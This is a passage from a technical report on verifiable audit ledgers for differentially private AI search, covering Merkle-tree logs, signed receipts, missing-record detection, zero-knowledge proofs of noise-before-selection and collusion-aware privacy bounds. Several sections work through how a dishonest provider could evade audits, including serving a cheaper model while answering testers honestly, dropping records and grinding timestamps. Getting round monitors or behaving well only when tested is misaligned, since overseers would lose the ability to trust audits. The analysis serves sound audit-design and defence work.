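Website certificates are the best-known use of such ledgers. A certificate authority vouches that an encryption key belongs to a particular website. Browsers trust many authorities, and a careless or compromised one can issue a certificate for a site whose owner never asked for it. Certificate Transparency, which RFC 6962 specified in 2013, makes such certificates visible. Authorities submit their certificates to public logs, and each log returns a signed promise to include the certificate. Site owners, or monitoring services acting for them, search the logs for certificates the owners did not request.

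A site owner can recognise a suspicious certificate because the log shows the site's name. A query ledger shows hashes, in which a reader can recognise much less. Certificate logs can also be run by companies other than the authorities that issue the certificates, whereas Burnat's provider records its own conduct. Crosby and Wallach assume this less favourable arrangement, in which an untrusted logger is the log's only author. They conclude that such a log needs frequent audits, because a logger that knows nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught.

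Even for certificates, the specifications did not solve the split view. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can evade their audits by showing different versions to different clients, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They call gossip an active area of research and do not define it.

Logs can also fail by accident. In June 2021, a single flipped bit corrupted the hash of one entry in Yeti 2022, a log run by DigiCert, and the log signed a root based on the wrong hash. An outside monitor rebuilt the tree from the published entries and got a different root. A corrected tree would have been inconsistent with roots the log had already signed, so DigiCert could not repair the log and closed it to new certificates. The same hardware fault in a query ledger could make an honest provider fail its audit for the whole window, because Burnat's auditor returns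 a fail if any check fails. The provider could reduce the risk by having a second machine recompute each root before publication.

RFC 9162 formally replaced RFC 6962, but log operators have largely moved instead to static-ct-api, a newer interface that serves the tree as fixed files that are easy to store and copy. Let's Encrypt, one of the largest certificate authorities, announced in 2025 that it would retire its older logs in favour of this format. The underlying proofs have stayed the same. In the mailing-list thread *reference code for validating Merkle consistency proofs* (2025), a developer points to one piece of checking code that works in clients for both RFC 6962 and static-ct-api. Witnesses also have a common protocol, tlog-witness, from the open specification project C2SP. A provider of AI search could therefore use existing formats for its roots and co-signatures, but it would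 still have to find organisations willing to act as witnesses.

### Order by value instead of time

TAP resembles a query ledger more than certificate logs do, because its data are confidential. In one of Reijsbergen and colleagues' examples, an electricity retailer charges more when total demand is high, so each customer's bill depends on other customers' readings. Every hour, the retailer commits to one reading per customer and arranges the commitments in trees, sorted from the lowest reading to the highest. It then attaches these trees to a larger tree ordered by time. The sorting lets a customer verify a claimed minimum or median from a few entries, without seeing everyone's consumption.

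The auditor checks that the retailer only added data by rebuilding the old root and the new one from the latest entries and some older hashes, much as in the consistency proof above. It then checks the sorting by verifying, for each pair of neighbouring readings, a zero-knowledge proof that the second minus the first is not negative. For readings of 11, 13 and 24, the retailer proves that the differences, 2 and 11, are not negative without revealing them. These proofs take a lot of computation. An audit of about 15,000 customers for one period took seven minutes on a rented 16-core server, and Reijsbergen and colleagues suggest random checks for larger services.

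The timestamps in Burnat's ledger are public, so an auditor could check their order by reading them. TAP has a different advantage in that its auditors know how many entries to expect. Each customer contributes exactly one reading per period, and a regulator knows who the customers are, so a missing reading leaves a gap. The auditor of a query ledger has no expected count, because employees can ask any number of questions.

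## How would anyone notice a query missing from the ledger?

Suppose the firm's staff ask 10,000 questions in March, and the provider answers 200 of them with an ordinary search, adding no noise and writing no record. The ledger ends the month with 9,800 records, each with a valid proof, and every published root is consistent with the next. Nobody reading the ledger can tell that anything is missing. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) points out that a line nobody wrote leaves no gap in a hash chain. An unwritten record leaves no gap in a Merkle tree either.

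Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, borrows two terms from an international standard for auditing company accounts. "Occurrence" means that the recorded events really happened, so a ledger with invented queries fails on occurrence. "Completeness" means that every event has a record, so a ledger that lacks 200 real queries fails on completeness. Hashing fixes neither problem, because it protects a record only after the provider has entered it.

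### The receipt, item by item

Burnat relies on receipts to expose missing records. After adding a record and publishing the new root, the provider sends the account a signed statement:

| Item | Example | Use in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Account | login 217 | Identifies whose query it was |
| Hash of the query | SHA-256 of "Are there job cuts planned in Leeds?" | Must match the ledger record |
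| Hash of the top K | SHA-256 of the search result | Must match the ledger record |
| Position | 4,812 | Locates the record in the final ledger |
| Root | The root just after this record | Fixes the ledger's contents at that moment |
| Signature | Made with the provider's long-term key | Proves that the provider issued the receipt |

When the window closes, the employee's software sends the receipt to the auditor, who checks the signature and asks for an inclusion proof for position 4,812. The query hashes will differ if the provider has put another query there, and the hashes of the top K will differ if it has kept the query but changed the result. Either mismatch fails the audit, and the auditor can use the signature to show others that the provider has contradicted itself. An employee cannot fabricate this evidence without the provider's signing key.

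Each receipt gives its record's position in the ledger, so a provider that simply deletes a record risks being caught. If it removes record 4,812, every later record moves up one place and no longer matches the position on its receipt. A careful provider trying to cheat would therefore replace the record with an invented query, and then only the receipt for the missing query would fail Burnat's checks.

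A provider can also withhold the receipt. It cannot issue one until it has finished the record, which includes a proof that takes about nine seconds to produce for a large index. By then the employee may already have the answer. Burnat treats a missing receipt as evidence against the ledger, but the auditor cannot distinguish an employee who never received a receipt from one who lost it or never asked the question.

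Certificate logs avoid this delay by signing a promise first and adding the entry later. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) cites this precedent and notes that a separate rule must establish which events need a record. For a query ledger, the rule is simply that every query needs one. The provider could sign a promise containing the query's hash before starting the search, and the customer's software could refuse to show any answer that arrives without that promise.

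Even an honest provider has to decide what happens when the ledger breaks down. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), which concerns software that approves or blocks the actions of AI agents, reports that several published designs let logging "fail open", so the action goes ahead without a record. If a search service failed open during a ten-minute outage, the ledger would be missing ten minutes of queries even though nobody meant to hide them. The service could avoid this gap by "failing closed", or refusing queries until the ledger was working again, but staff would get no answers in the meantime.

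### How many receipts are enough?

Burnat's guarantee assumes that at least one account outside any coalition submits its receipts. If no such account did, a provider could leave any query out of the ledger.

One account is not much, though. Suppose the provider issues receipts for all queries, then replaces a random fraction f of the records with invented ones. Each submitted receipt has a chance f of belonging to a missing record, so m receipts expose the provider with probability

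1 − (1 − f)^m.

If 1% of the records are missing, checking one receipt against the ledger has a 1% chance of revealing a gap. Checking 100 receipts raises the chance to about 63%, and checking 459 raises it to 99%. If 0.1% are missing, a 99% chance takes about 4,600 receipts (own calculation).

An employee who asks twenty questions in the month and submits every receipt satisfies Burnat's assumption, but has only an 18% chance of exposing a provider that dropped 1% of the records (own working). Burnat's theorem still concludes that the deployed search meets the privacy limit if the auditor checks every recorded proof and the audit passes. That conclusion is too strong, because the auditor has checked only the recorded queries, and twenty receipts give little evidence of how many queries are missing.

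Zhao's scheme suits this case better because it allows the evidence to contradict a claim, support it or leave it undecidable. One properly authenticated exception contradicts a claim about every action, while support requires evidence that the records cover all of them. In Zhao's worked example, a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its AI agent sent outside the firm in March. For one email, the agent's log shows no approval, and the approval server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. Zhao classes that email as undecidable. Burnat's auditor can only pass or fail the provider, so an audit with twenty matching receipts gets the same verdict as one with all 10,000.

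### When the provider chooses what to omit

The formula above assumes that the provider picks its omissions at random, which a dishonest provider has no reason to do. A more realistic calculation starts from the queries it wants to hide. If it omits n of them, and each one's receipt has an independent chance p of reaching the auditor, the chance of detection is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With 100 omitted queries and p = 5%, that is 99.4%. If none of their receipts can reach the auditor (p = 0), the chance is zero, however many receipts other users send (own working).

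Accounts that pool answers to get around the privacy limit have a p close to zero, because submitting receipts would draw attention to them. The provider most wants to leave out these accounts' queries, since its estimate of cooperating accounts has to stay within the cap. Suppose the cap is ten and thirty accounts are working together. The provider can watch the group form and, once ten of its members appear in the ledger, keep the other twenty out. All the honest employees submit their receipts, and every receipt matches the ledger. The audit passes with a privacy figure calculated for ten accounts, although thirty have pooled their answers.

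The provider and the coalition don't need an agreement, because the same missing records help the provider pass the audit and help the accounts go unnoticed.

Designers of earlier access logs faced the same problem and assumed it would not arise. *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for tracking requests such as those police make for phone records. An officer enters each request in an append-only log, and the phone company answers the requests it finds there. The paper assumes that officers and the company do not collude, because together they could bypass the log. Its argument that the log is complete depends on this assumption, which is easier to defend for a police force and a phone company than for a search provider that can fail its audit because of what its customers did.

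### Counting queries outside the provider

To support the claim that a log contains every external action, Zhao requires comparing the log with an independent record that every such action has to reach. In the email example, that record is the firm's mail gateway log, which the agent does not write. The comparison runs in both directions, so it can expose invented entries as well as missing ones.

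The four-hundred-person firm could do the same by routing all searches through its own gateway. If the gateway counts 10,000 queries in March and the ledger has 9,800 for this tenant, 200 are missing. The firm can find this out without the colluding employees' receipts. If the gateway also keeps the hash of each query, the firm can work out which ones are missing and who sent them. The method fails for anyone who can reach the service by another route, such as a personal laptop at home. Zhao lists actions that bypass every recorded path among the things such a check cannot settle.

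The firm should also keep the receipts on systems that the provider does not run. *Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a log operator that returns only ten of twenty receipts. These ten pass every cryptographic check, and the owner has no sign that the others are missing. One remedy in the paper is to send each receipt to several independent logs, so that no single operator can suppress it. If the firm's software did this automatically, submitting receipts would no longer depend on employees' goodwill.

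When no log is complete, statistics can sometimes help estimate how many queries are missing from all of them. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* uses capture-recapture, a method for estimating the size of a hidden population from incomplete lists. Suppose the gateway has logged 900 queries, the staff's laptops have logged 800, and 720 appear in both logs. The gateway logged 90% of the queries that the laptops logged. If it logged 90% of all queries, there were 1,000 in total, of which 20 are in neither log (own working).

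This works only if the two logs miss queries independently of each other. In the paper's tests, the estimated range contained the true number about 95% of the time when the records had exact identifiers. That fell to about 19% when the chance of loss depended on what the action was. A coalition that hides its queries from both logs creates this kind of dependence, so the method suits accidental gaps better than deliberate ones.

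### Behaving well only when tested

An auditor could look for unrecorded searches by asking questions from ordinary-looking accounts, but the provider might recognise the questions as tests. Hosted language models have a similar problem, since a company can advertise an expensive model and answer most customers with a cheaper one.

In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, Liu (2026) examines a weakness in SVIP, an earlier test for whether a provider has substituted a cheaper model for the one it advertises. The SVIP tester asks for evidence of the model's internal state after the service has answered, so the provider can send customers replies from the cheaper model and run the advertised one only to respond to the tester.

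Liu's protocol makes the provider commit before it knows what the tester will ask to see:

1. While the model produces an answer, the provider records a sketch of its internal state at each token, a token being a word or part of a word. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the state down into many features of which only a few are active at once, and keeps the 32 most active.
2. It hashes the sketches into a Merkle tree, together with the hashes of the question and answer, and publishes the root alongside the answer.
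3. The tester picks some token positions at random, and the provider opens the sketches for those positions.
4. The tester checks them against the root and compares them with the advertised model's known behaviour on 96 reference prompts. If they differ by more than a fixed threshold, the tester rejects the session.

Liu tested both approaches on eleven substitutes for two small open models. The new protocol caught all of them, and the SVIP-style test caught none. Liu set the new protocol's threshold at the highest score among 112 honest runs, so none of those runs exceeded it. The lowest-scoring substitute, a smaller model that Liu had trained to imitate the advertised one's internal state with full access to the reference prompts, still scored 2.8 times the threshold. The extra work added at most 2.1% to running time when the server handled 32 requests together, and 18.5% when it handled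 one at a time. The largest model tested had nine billion parameters, well below the size of leading commercial models.

The commitment does not prove that the customer's answer came from the model in the sketches. A provider could still run both models, commit to the advertised model's sketches and send the customer the cheaper model's reply. Liu's defence is that this would save the provider almost nothing, because on the system tested it took 97% as long as honest service.

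That defence does not work for private search, where the provider cheats to give better answers rather than to save computing time. It could run two searches for every question, an exact one for the employee's answer and a noisy one for the ledger. The second search takes little time compared with the nine-second proof. The record, the proof and the receipt would all be consistent, and no query would be missing from the ledger. The only discrepancy would be between the documents used for the answer and the documents in the record.

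The customer can notice this only if they know which documents the search returned. Burnat's experiments assume a service that gives users the identifiers of the top K documents. With such a service, the customer's software could hash the list and compare it with the receipt. Staff at the four-hundred-person firm see only the finished answer, so they have nothing to compare. Even a matching list would not prove that the language model used only those documents, because Burnat's proofs do not extend beyond the search.

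Liu's protocol also does not cover unaudited sessions. Like the receipt, it binds the provider to what it did in sessions that carry a commitment.

### Signatures from both sides

The strongest treatment of completeness is in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which presents TokenProv, a protocol for checking the bill when an AI agent makes many calls to language models. Three parties stand between the user's request and the bill: the harness (the software that runs the agent), a broker that chooses where to send each call, and the provider that runs the model. Any of them might cheat. For instance, a broker could charge twice for one genuine call and leave out another, and checking each receipt separately would not reveal the problem.

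The user first signs a policy that limits the models, the number of calls and the total cost. The harness then gives every call a fresh identifier. When it passes a call to the broker, it signs a commitment to the contents, which the broker checks and countersigns. The broker and the provider do the same at the next handoff, and their record includes a hash of the first record. Both sides of each handoff keep a copy of the record. After running the model, the provider signs a receipt for the usage and the charge.

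The auditor collects the handoffs, including any that a party submits independently of the bill, and lists the calls that the provider accepted. Each accepted call must have exactly one receipt in the bill, and no other call may have any. For example, if the provider accepted calls A, B and C but the bill contains receipts for A, A and C, then A has an extra receipt and B has none. The auditor also recalculates the total from the verified charges. If required evidence has not arrived by the deadline, the audit counts as incomplete.

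Du and colleagues measured the protocol's overhead on five models, with eight calls in each request. Throughput was between 94.4% and 107.4% of an unprotected system's. The figures above 100% presumably reflect variation between runs on shared processors, since the protocol only adds work. It added 54–66 milliseconds of work per request while the user waited. In these runs, the provider signed its receipts but did not prove that it had run the right model.

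In a separate test, proofs of the charges took about 150 milliseconds per call. The provider can delay this work by issuing a receipt containing a commitment to the private evidence and generating the proof only if an auditor asks for it. For eight calls, this cut the protocol's delay from 1.2 seconds to 9 milliseconds, with almost no change in the total work. A query ledger could use the same method to issue receipts immediately instead of waiting nine seconds for each proof.

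To test the audit, Du and colleagues ran 100 simulated attacks with up to sixteen attempts each. The attacker could re-sign records for the harness and the broker, and in some tests for the provider. After each rejection, the attacker learned which check had failed. It tried duplicate receipts, missing receipts, false totals, evidence moved from one call to another and unauthorised models. TokenProv rejected all 1,600 attempts and accepted all 100 honest controls. A simpler system that checked only the signatures on individual records accepted the first attempt in every attack.

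A third system also rejected all 1,600. It had the two-sided handoffs and the one-to-one matching but not the rest of TokenProv, so those two features seem to be enough to stop these attacks. The attacker also had no way to alter or destroy the handoffs that other parties had kept. The result therefore applies when someone honest still holds the evidence, and Du and colleagues tested separately what happens when nobody does:

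| Who colludes | Conflicting handoff held by someone else | Audits passed |
|---|---|---|
| Broker and provider | Yes, the harness has one | 0 of 500 |
| Harness and broker | None | 500 of 500 |
| Harness, broker and provider | None | 500 of 500 |

In Burnat's protocol, only the provider signs. With two-sided handoffs, the account's software would sign each query together with a fresh random identifier, and the provider would countersign before searching. The auditor would match countersigned queries to ledger records one to one. Provider and customer would both hold evidence before the search began, and the provider could no longer enter made-up queries under an honest customer's name. The identifier could also serve as the customer's random number in the noise calculation.

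### Omissions that still escape

Two-sided signatures do not stop a provider and a coalition of accounts from agreeing to keep queries off the ledger. The accounts send unsigned queries, the provider answers them, and neither keeps any evidence. Routing searches through the firm's gateway would leave evidence there too, so the colluders would have to avoid the gateway or corrupt whoever runs it.

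If the provider issued receipts before dropping the records, the omission stays hidden only if everyone who has a receipt keeps quiet. If there are twenty hidden accounts, and each account holder has a 2% chance of later giving a receipt to the auditor, perhaps after a dismissal or a quarrel, the chance of exposure is about 33% (own calculation). A provider that issued no receipts does not face this risk.

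The provider's own staff can also search the index without using a customer account. Nobody outside the company would expect a receipt, and a gateway at the customer's end would not count the search. Preventing these searches would require control over the index. For example, the customer could encrypt its documents before uploading them and release the key only to attested hardware running software that records every search. The provider would then have no readable copy to search outside the ledger, as long as the hardware was secure and the software allowed no other access to the documents.

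## How is it proved that noise was added before selection?

Every record in the ledger includes a zero-knowledge proof about the search that produced it. Most importantly, the proof must show that the provider added noise to the scores before choosing the documents.

Suppose an index holds three documents that score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for a question, and the service returns only the top one (K = 1). A provider that selects before adding noise always returns the document that scored 0.9. If it adds noise to all three scores before selecting, the choice becomes random. With the noise for ε = 0.5 and δ = one in a million, the documents are returned in about 35%, 33% and 32% of searches, respectively (own working).

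If the first document is replaced with one that scores 0, the effect depends on whether noise or selection comes first. With noise first, that slot's share of wins falls from 34.9% to 32.5%, a factor of 1.07, which is within the factor of 1.65 that ε = 0.5 allows. With selection first, the share falls from 100% to zero. No value of ε permits that, and a δ large enough to permit it would leave no privacy guarantee (own working).

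*ScoreShield* (Razeghi and Rahimi, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to the whole list of similarity scores, then clips each score to the range from −1 to 1. It relies on a standard result that a calculation cannot weaken the guarantee if it uses only the noised scores and not the documents. The provider can therefore clip the scores, rank them and take the top K after adding the noise. The paper's definitions also allow a replaced document's score to change from −1 to 1, which supports the earlier doubt about Burnat's sensitivity of 1.

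### The four claims in each proof

Burnat's proof establishes four claims together:

1. The provider computed the question's vector with the committed embedder.
2. It derived the noise from the committed seed and the public details of the query.
3. The top K are the documents with the highest noised scores in the committed index.
4. Every document vector used came from the index of the tenant that asked.

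The first claim is hard to prove because the embedder is a neural network, and the provider has to prove that it ran the network correctly. *V3DB* leaves this step out and takes the question's vector as given. Burnat includes the step among the claims, but the estimate of the proof's size seems to omit it. For an index of 1,000 documents, the estimate is 98,000 constraints, the equations that make up a proof. The embedder in the largest experiment has about 33 million weights, far too many for a proof of that size (own working).

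For the second claim, the provider has to show that

noise = DGS(H(seed ‖ account ‖ tenant ‖ hash of the query ‖ timestamp); σ).

DGS is a discrete Gaussian sampler, which turns a hash into whole-number noise that closely follows a bell curve. The same inputs always give the same noise, so the provider cannot get different noise without changing an input. The seed stays hidden inside the proof, and the other inputs are in the ledger record.

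The sampler must draw separate noise for each document. If it added the same number to all three scores in the example, the first document would still score highest every time, even though each score, taken alone, would have the right bell curve. Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, warn about servers that draw correlated noise like this while appearing to follow the protocol. Burnat requires independent noise for each score but leaves the details of the sampler to a separate specification, so an auditor would need to read that specification before trusting any proof.

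The third claim has to cover the documents that were not selected as well as those that were. Suppose the provider wants to return the second document. It could prove that document's score of 0.5 correctly and assert without proof that the first document scored −5. To prevent this, Burnat has the provider commit to the scores of all N documents and prove them jointly using a technique called a sumcheck.

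The check essentially multiplies each score by a random weight and adds up the results. With weights of 3, 1 and 2, the true scores give 2.7 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.4. Combining the three document vectors with the same weights and scoring the result against the question must also give 3.4. With the false score of −5, the weighted sum of the scores would be −14.3. The weights come from such a large range that a false list of scores has almost no chance of matching.

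The fourth claim protects tenants from each other. If a faulty router sent the firm's question to a competitor's index, the provider could not produce a valid proof, because the vectors would not match the firm's commitment.

### Why the seed must stay secret

Burnat considers and rejects having the provider reveal the seed once the window has closed. The auditor could then recompute all the noise and would not need a proof of the second claim, but the noise protects the documents only as long as nobody except the provider knows it.

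Suppose the noise in one search was −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The noised scores are then 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, and the search returns the second document. An employee who later learns the noise can work out that the first document's exact score exceeded the second's by less than 0.5 (the real gap was 0.4). Every other answer the employee has kept adds another inequality, and enough of them narrow the scores to a small range. If the provider opened March's seed in April, anyone who had saved answers in March could do this.

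A single 32-byte seed also generates the noise for every tenant, so leaking it would remove the protection for the whole service in that window. The provider should delete the seed after finishing the window's last proof, although it cannot prove that no copy survives (own working).

A careless provider could also choose a guessable seed, such as a date, which anyone could recover from the published hash by trial and error. Burnat's protocol calls for a random seed, but the proof shows only that the noise came from the committed seed, not that the seed was random.

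Even a random seed is safe only from attackers with limited computing power, since one with unlimited power could recover it from its hash. In *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, Biswas and Cormode (2022) prove that no protocol can both hide the noise from an auditor with unlimited computing power and stop a provider with unlimited computing power from cheating, so some limit of this kind is unavoidable.

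### Can the provider pick noise that suits it?

Biswas and Cormode point out that a dishonest organisation can distort a result and blame the private noise. A search provider could promote a document this way, or give accurate answers while appearing to add noise.

The provider writes the timestamp that goes into the noise, so it can try timestamps until it gets the outcome it wants. The number of tries this takes depends on the size of the index. With 100,000 documents, five results per search and noise strong enough to make the ranking nearly random, a given document appears in the results about once in 20,000 searches. If timestamps are in microseconds, 20,000 tries cover a fiftieth of a second, and no auditor would notice a clock that was wrong by that much. The tries also take little computing. If the sampler generates each document's noise separately, the provider can check the one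 document it cares about first and discard most tries immediately.

Placing two chosen documents is much harder than placing one. They appear together about once in 500 million searches, which would put the timestamp off by around eight minutes. Reproducing the exact top five would take about 8 × 10²² tries, which is infeasible (all figures are this report's own calculations). So the provider cannot restore the exact search, but it can place one document almost at will, which is enough for membership inference.

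Coarser timestamps would help. If the protocol allowed only whole seconds and the auditor tolerated a total error of up to a minute, the provider would have 60 values to try. That would raise a document's chance from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 330 (own working).

Could the auditor close the gap by contributing randomness? Biswas and Cormode show how to combine two sources so that the noise is both fair and secret. Their protocol is for publishing counts, such as the number of people who gave a certain answer in a survey:

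1. The publisher picks a series of private bits, commits to them, and proves that each is 0 or 1.
2. The publisher and the verifier jointly draw one public coin for each bit. Each side commits to a random number before either reveals its own, and the sum decides the coin, so neither can steer it.
3. Wherever the coin is 1, the publisher flips its private bit.
4. It adds the number of ones to the true count and publishes the total. The verifier checks the total against the commitments without seeing the bits.

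Suppose the publisher commits to 1, 1, 1, 1 to push the count up. If the coins come out as 0, 1, 1, 0, the final bits are 1, 0, 0, 1. A fair coin makes each final bit fair, whatever the publisher chose. Outsiders who see the coins still don't know the private bits.

This method would need far too many committed bits to be used directly for search. The paper's formula gives about 1,450 bits for one count at ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, so an index of 100,000 documents would need about 145 million committed bits for every question (own working).

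A version with less overhead applies the idea to the seed. The provider commits to its seed, the auditor then publishes a random value, and the noise formula uses both. This stops the provider from trying seeds against questions it can predict. The provider can still try as many timestamps as before, because it knows both values by the time a question arrives. It also doesn't protect a guessable seed, since the auditor's value is public.

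The fresh randomness has to arrive after the provider has fixed the rest of the record, so that the provider can't try different timestamps. An auditor could supply it for each query, but every search would then have to wait for the auditor. The random number from the customer's software, suggested earlier, would avoid that wait and work as well if the provider has to use the number it receives. The provider could still reject an inconvenient query with an error message and get another draw when the software retries with a new number. The auditor would therefore have to count failed attempts too, which is possible if both sides sign every query before the search begins (own working).

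### Proving the top K without sorting

For the third claim, the provider must also show that no losing document had a higher noised score than a winner. It could sort all the scores inside the proof, but this takes a lot of computation. Every comparison requires many equations, and a proof's equations are fixed in advance, so the provider cannot skip steps that a particular query does not need. *V3DB*, which proves ordinary searches without noise, avoids the sorting.

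Suppose a search should return the two documents nearest the question, and the four candidates are at distances 7, 2, 9 and 4. The provider sorts them outside the proof and submits the list 2, 4, 9, 7. The proof must then show two things.

The proof first shows that both lists contain the same numbers, which is called multiset equality. For each list, the check subtracts every number from the same random value and multiplies the results. If the random value is 10, the original list (7, 2, 9, 4) gives 3 × 8 × 1 × 6 = 144, and the submitted list (2, 4, 9, 7) gives 8 × 6 × 1 × 3 = 144. If the provider had changed the 2 to a 3, the product would be 126. In practice, the check first packs each document's identifier and distance into one number, so the provider cannot attach a good distance to the wrong document.

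The second is that the winners are in the right place. To check this, it is enough to compare 2 with 4, then 4 with 9 and 4 with 7, which are called the boundary checks. The order of 9 and 7 doesn't matter, because neither is a winner. For the nearest 100 of 16,384 candidates, this method needs 16,383 comparisons. Sorting by repeated passes, as in *V3DB*'s baseline, would take about 1.6 million (own working).

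*V3DB* applies these checks to IVF-PQ, a common index that saves time by searching only part of the collection. The provider groups the document vectors into lists, each around a central point called a centroid. It then compresses each vector by splitting its offset from the centroid into blocks and replacing each block with the number of the closest codebook entry. In the main tests, this reduces a vector to eight bytes.

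Because the proof has a fixed size, every list must have the same length. The provider moves documents out of lists that are too full and pads the others with empty slots. It hashes each list into a Merkle tree, then builds a second tree from the centroids and the roots of those trees. The root of the second tree and a hash of the codebooks form the public commitment to that snapshot.

A search then takes five steps:

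1. Measure the distance from the question to every centroid.
2. Choose the lists with the nearest centroids.
3. For each chosen list, build a table of distances from the question to the codebook entries.
4. Estimate each document's distance by adding up the matching table entries, and give empty slots a distance too large to win.
5. Return the documents with the smallest distances.

The two checks replace sorting in steps 2 and 5. In step 4, a related check shows that every number the provider added up appears in the tables. The provider runs the search as usual and produces a proof only if someone challenges the result.

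The tests used a server with 256 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. On an index with 65,536 slots, the new method cut the baseline's proving time from 527 seconds to 24 and its peak memory from 747 GiB to 447. On an index with 8,192 slots, proving time fell from 2.9 seconds to 0.8. The baseline was slightly faster only in a deliberately trivial search that returned one document. Checking a proof from the new method took 6 to 11 milliseconds.

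*V3DB* also reports proving times for two standard collections of a million image vectors each, which padding expanded to about 2.1 million slots:

| Collection | Lists searched | Proving time | True nearest vector ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT1M, 128 numbers per vector | 8 of 1,024 | 6.4 s | 45% |
| SIFT1M | 64 of 8,192 | 29 s | 50% |
| GIST1M, 960 numbers per vector | 4 of 512 | 13 s | 15% |
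| GIST1M | 64 of 8,192 | 264 s | 19% |

In the fast setting, the million vectors of SIFT1M took less time than the index of 65,536 slots. The test on that smaller index searched an eighth of its lists, while the tests in the table searched one in 128. The low accuracy comes mostly from compression. An ordinary IVF-PQ index with the same settings scored within about half a percentage point of these results.

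Burnat's audit could use the same equality and boundary checks on noised scores (own working). However, IVF-PQ's search method does not fit that audit.

### Fast indexes select before the noise

In step 2, the service chooses lists by their exact distances. If it adds noise in step 4 or 5, it has already made a first selection without noise. A document in a list that wasn't chosen cannot be returned, however much noise the service adds later.

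HNSW, the usual choice for large collections, has the same problem. As it follows links between similar documents, it keeps a short list of the best candidates so far, which it chooses by exact distance.

Suppose the service takes the earlier scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, keeps the best two documents as candidates, adds noise to their scores and returns the winner. At the noise level used before, the second document wins about 49% of the time. If a document that scores 0.95 replaces the third, the second document is no longer a candidate, and its chance of winning falls to zero however much noise the service adds (own working).

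Burnat's largest experiment used HNSW on a million passages, with a candidate list of 128 and five results per search. If a service adds heavy noise only to those 128 scores, each candidate has about a 4% chance of appearing in the results. An employee who has a copy of a memo can write a question that closely matches it and ask it 100 times. If the memo is in the index, it will almost certainly be a candidate, and it has about a 98% chance of appearing at least once. If it isn't in the index, it will never appear (own working). The experiment may not have been able to reveal this leak, because it swapped the target for a passage that scored only 0.133 lower, so both could well have been candidates.

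The audit does not allow this shortcut, because Burnat's proof covers all N scores. A provider that uses HNSW in the ordinary way could not honestly produce the proof. It would have to run a second, complete search to record in the ledger, and the two searches would usually return different documents.

A provider also cannot use the faster proof that Avramov and colleagues made for HNSW, because it shows that the search followed the exact distances, whereas here noise must be added before selection. Their method proves a search over a million vectors in 0.8 seconds and over 100 million in 2.0 seconds, because the proof covers only the documents that the search visits. With settings practical enough to deploy, the search finds the true nearest vector more than 90% of the time on every collection they tested.

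Adding noise to every distance computed during the search would not solve the problem either. The links still depend on the exact vectors, so the route could reveal something about the documents. Heavy noise would also scatter the highest scores across the collection, so following links between similar documents would no longer lead to them. These indexes are fast because they rule out most documents early, but the privacy guarantee doesn't allow any document to be ruled out by its exact score (own working).

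*Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* (2019) describes a similar shortcut for finding the most frequent items in a database, in which the private step reads only a preselected part of the data. The method sets a noisy threshold above the count of the most frequent item left out, and returns only items above it. An item that one person's data could push into or out of the preselected part therefore has almost no chance of being returned.

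This works well when the leading items have counts in the thousands and one person changes each count by at most 1. For ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the threshold must be about 15 above the best item left out. Similarity scores never differ by more than 2, so the search would nearly always return nothing (own working).

A more promising fix is to choose the lists without looking at the private documents. If the provider computed the centroids from public text, the choice of lists would depend only on the question. The provider would then add noise to every slot in those lists, which in the fast SIFT1M setting means 16,384 slots instead of two million. It would also have to allow empty slots to be selected and stop moving documents between lists, because otherwise adding one document could change which others the search can reach. None of the systems described here does this, and it would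 need a separate privacy proof (own working).

For a small index, the provider can score every document instead of using the shortcut. Scoring 100,000 documents with 384 numbers each takes about 38 million multiplications, or roughly ten milliseconds on an ordinary processor (own working). The four-hundred-person firm would not notice the delay. A provider with a hundred million documents per tenant could not score them all for every question at a reasonable price, and would have to choose between its fast index and Burnat's guarantee.

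## What privacy does a passing audit certify when accounts pool their answers?

Even if the provider adds the right noise to every search, the privacy limit applies to each account separately. Suppose ten employees search for the same personnel memo and compare their results. Each stays within ε = 1, but together they have ten times as many noisy results as each has alone, and averaging them reduces the noise. The provider cannot see this happen, because the employees compare results after the service has answered.

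Burnat extends differential privacy to cover such groups. The extended definition, collusion differential privacy, still compares two indexes D and D′ that differ in one document. In place of one account's results, it considers the transcript, which is everything that k accounts receive during the audit window. A search is (ε, δ, k)-collusion-private if, for every such pair of indexes, every set S of possible transcripts and every strategy the k accounts might follow,

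Pr[transcript(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[transcript(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The accounts may share all they know, choose each question based on every earlier answer, and use up every account's question limit. With k = 1, this is the ordinary limit for a single account.

The danger comes from accounts within the same tenant, since other tenants' accounts search other indexes. If access control fails, for instance because of a misconfigured router, Burnat's bound also includes the outside accounts in the coalition.

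### From one question to ten accounts

The bound follows in four steps. First, the provider divides an account's budget among the n questions the account may ask:

ε_q = ε_acc / √(2n ln(1/δ_acc)) and δ_q = δ_acc / n.

With ε_acc = 1, δ_acc = 10⁻⁶ and n = 10,000, each question gets ε_q ≈ 0.0019 and δ_q = 10⁻¹⁰.

Second, Burnat treats the coalition as a single person. The amount of noise does not depend on who asks, so ten accounts with 10,000 questions each can learn exactly what one account with 100,000 questions could.

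Third, a standard result called advanced composition gives the total for many small losses. If each of m results is (ε₀, δ₀)-private, all of them together are (ε′, mδ₀ + δ′)-private, where

ε′ = √(2m ln(1/δ′)) · ε₀ + m · ε₀ · (e^ε₀ − 1).

The first term grows with √m because each noisy result shifts the odds slightly towards or away from the truth, and shifts in opposite directions partly cancel. The second term reflects a slight average drift towards the truth.

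Finally, setting m = kn makes n cancel:

ε_k = √k · ε_acc · √(ln(1/δ′) / ln(1/δ_acc)) + a remainder of at most k · ε_acc² / ln(1/δ_acc).

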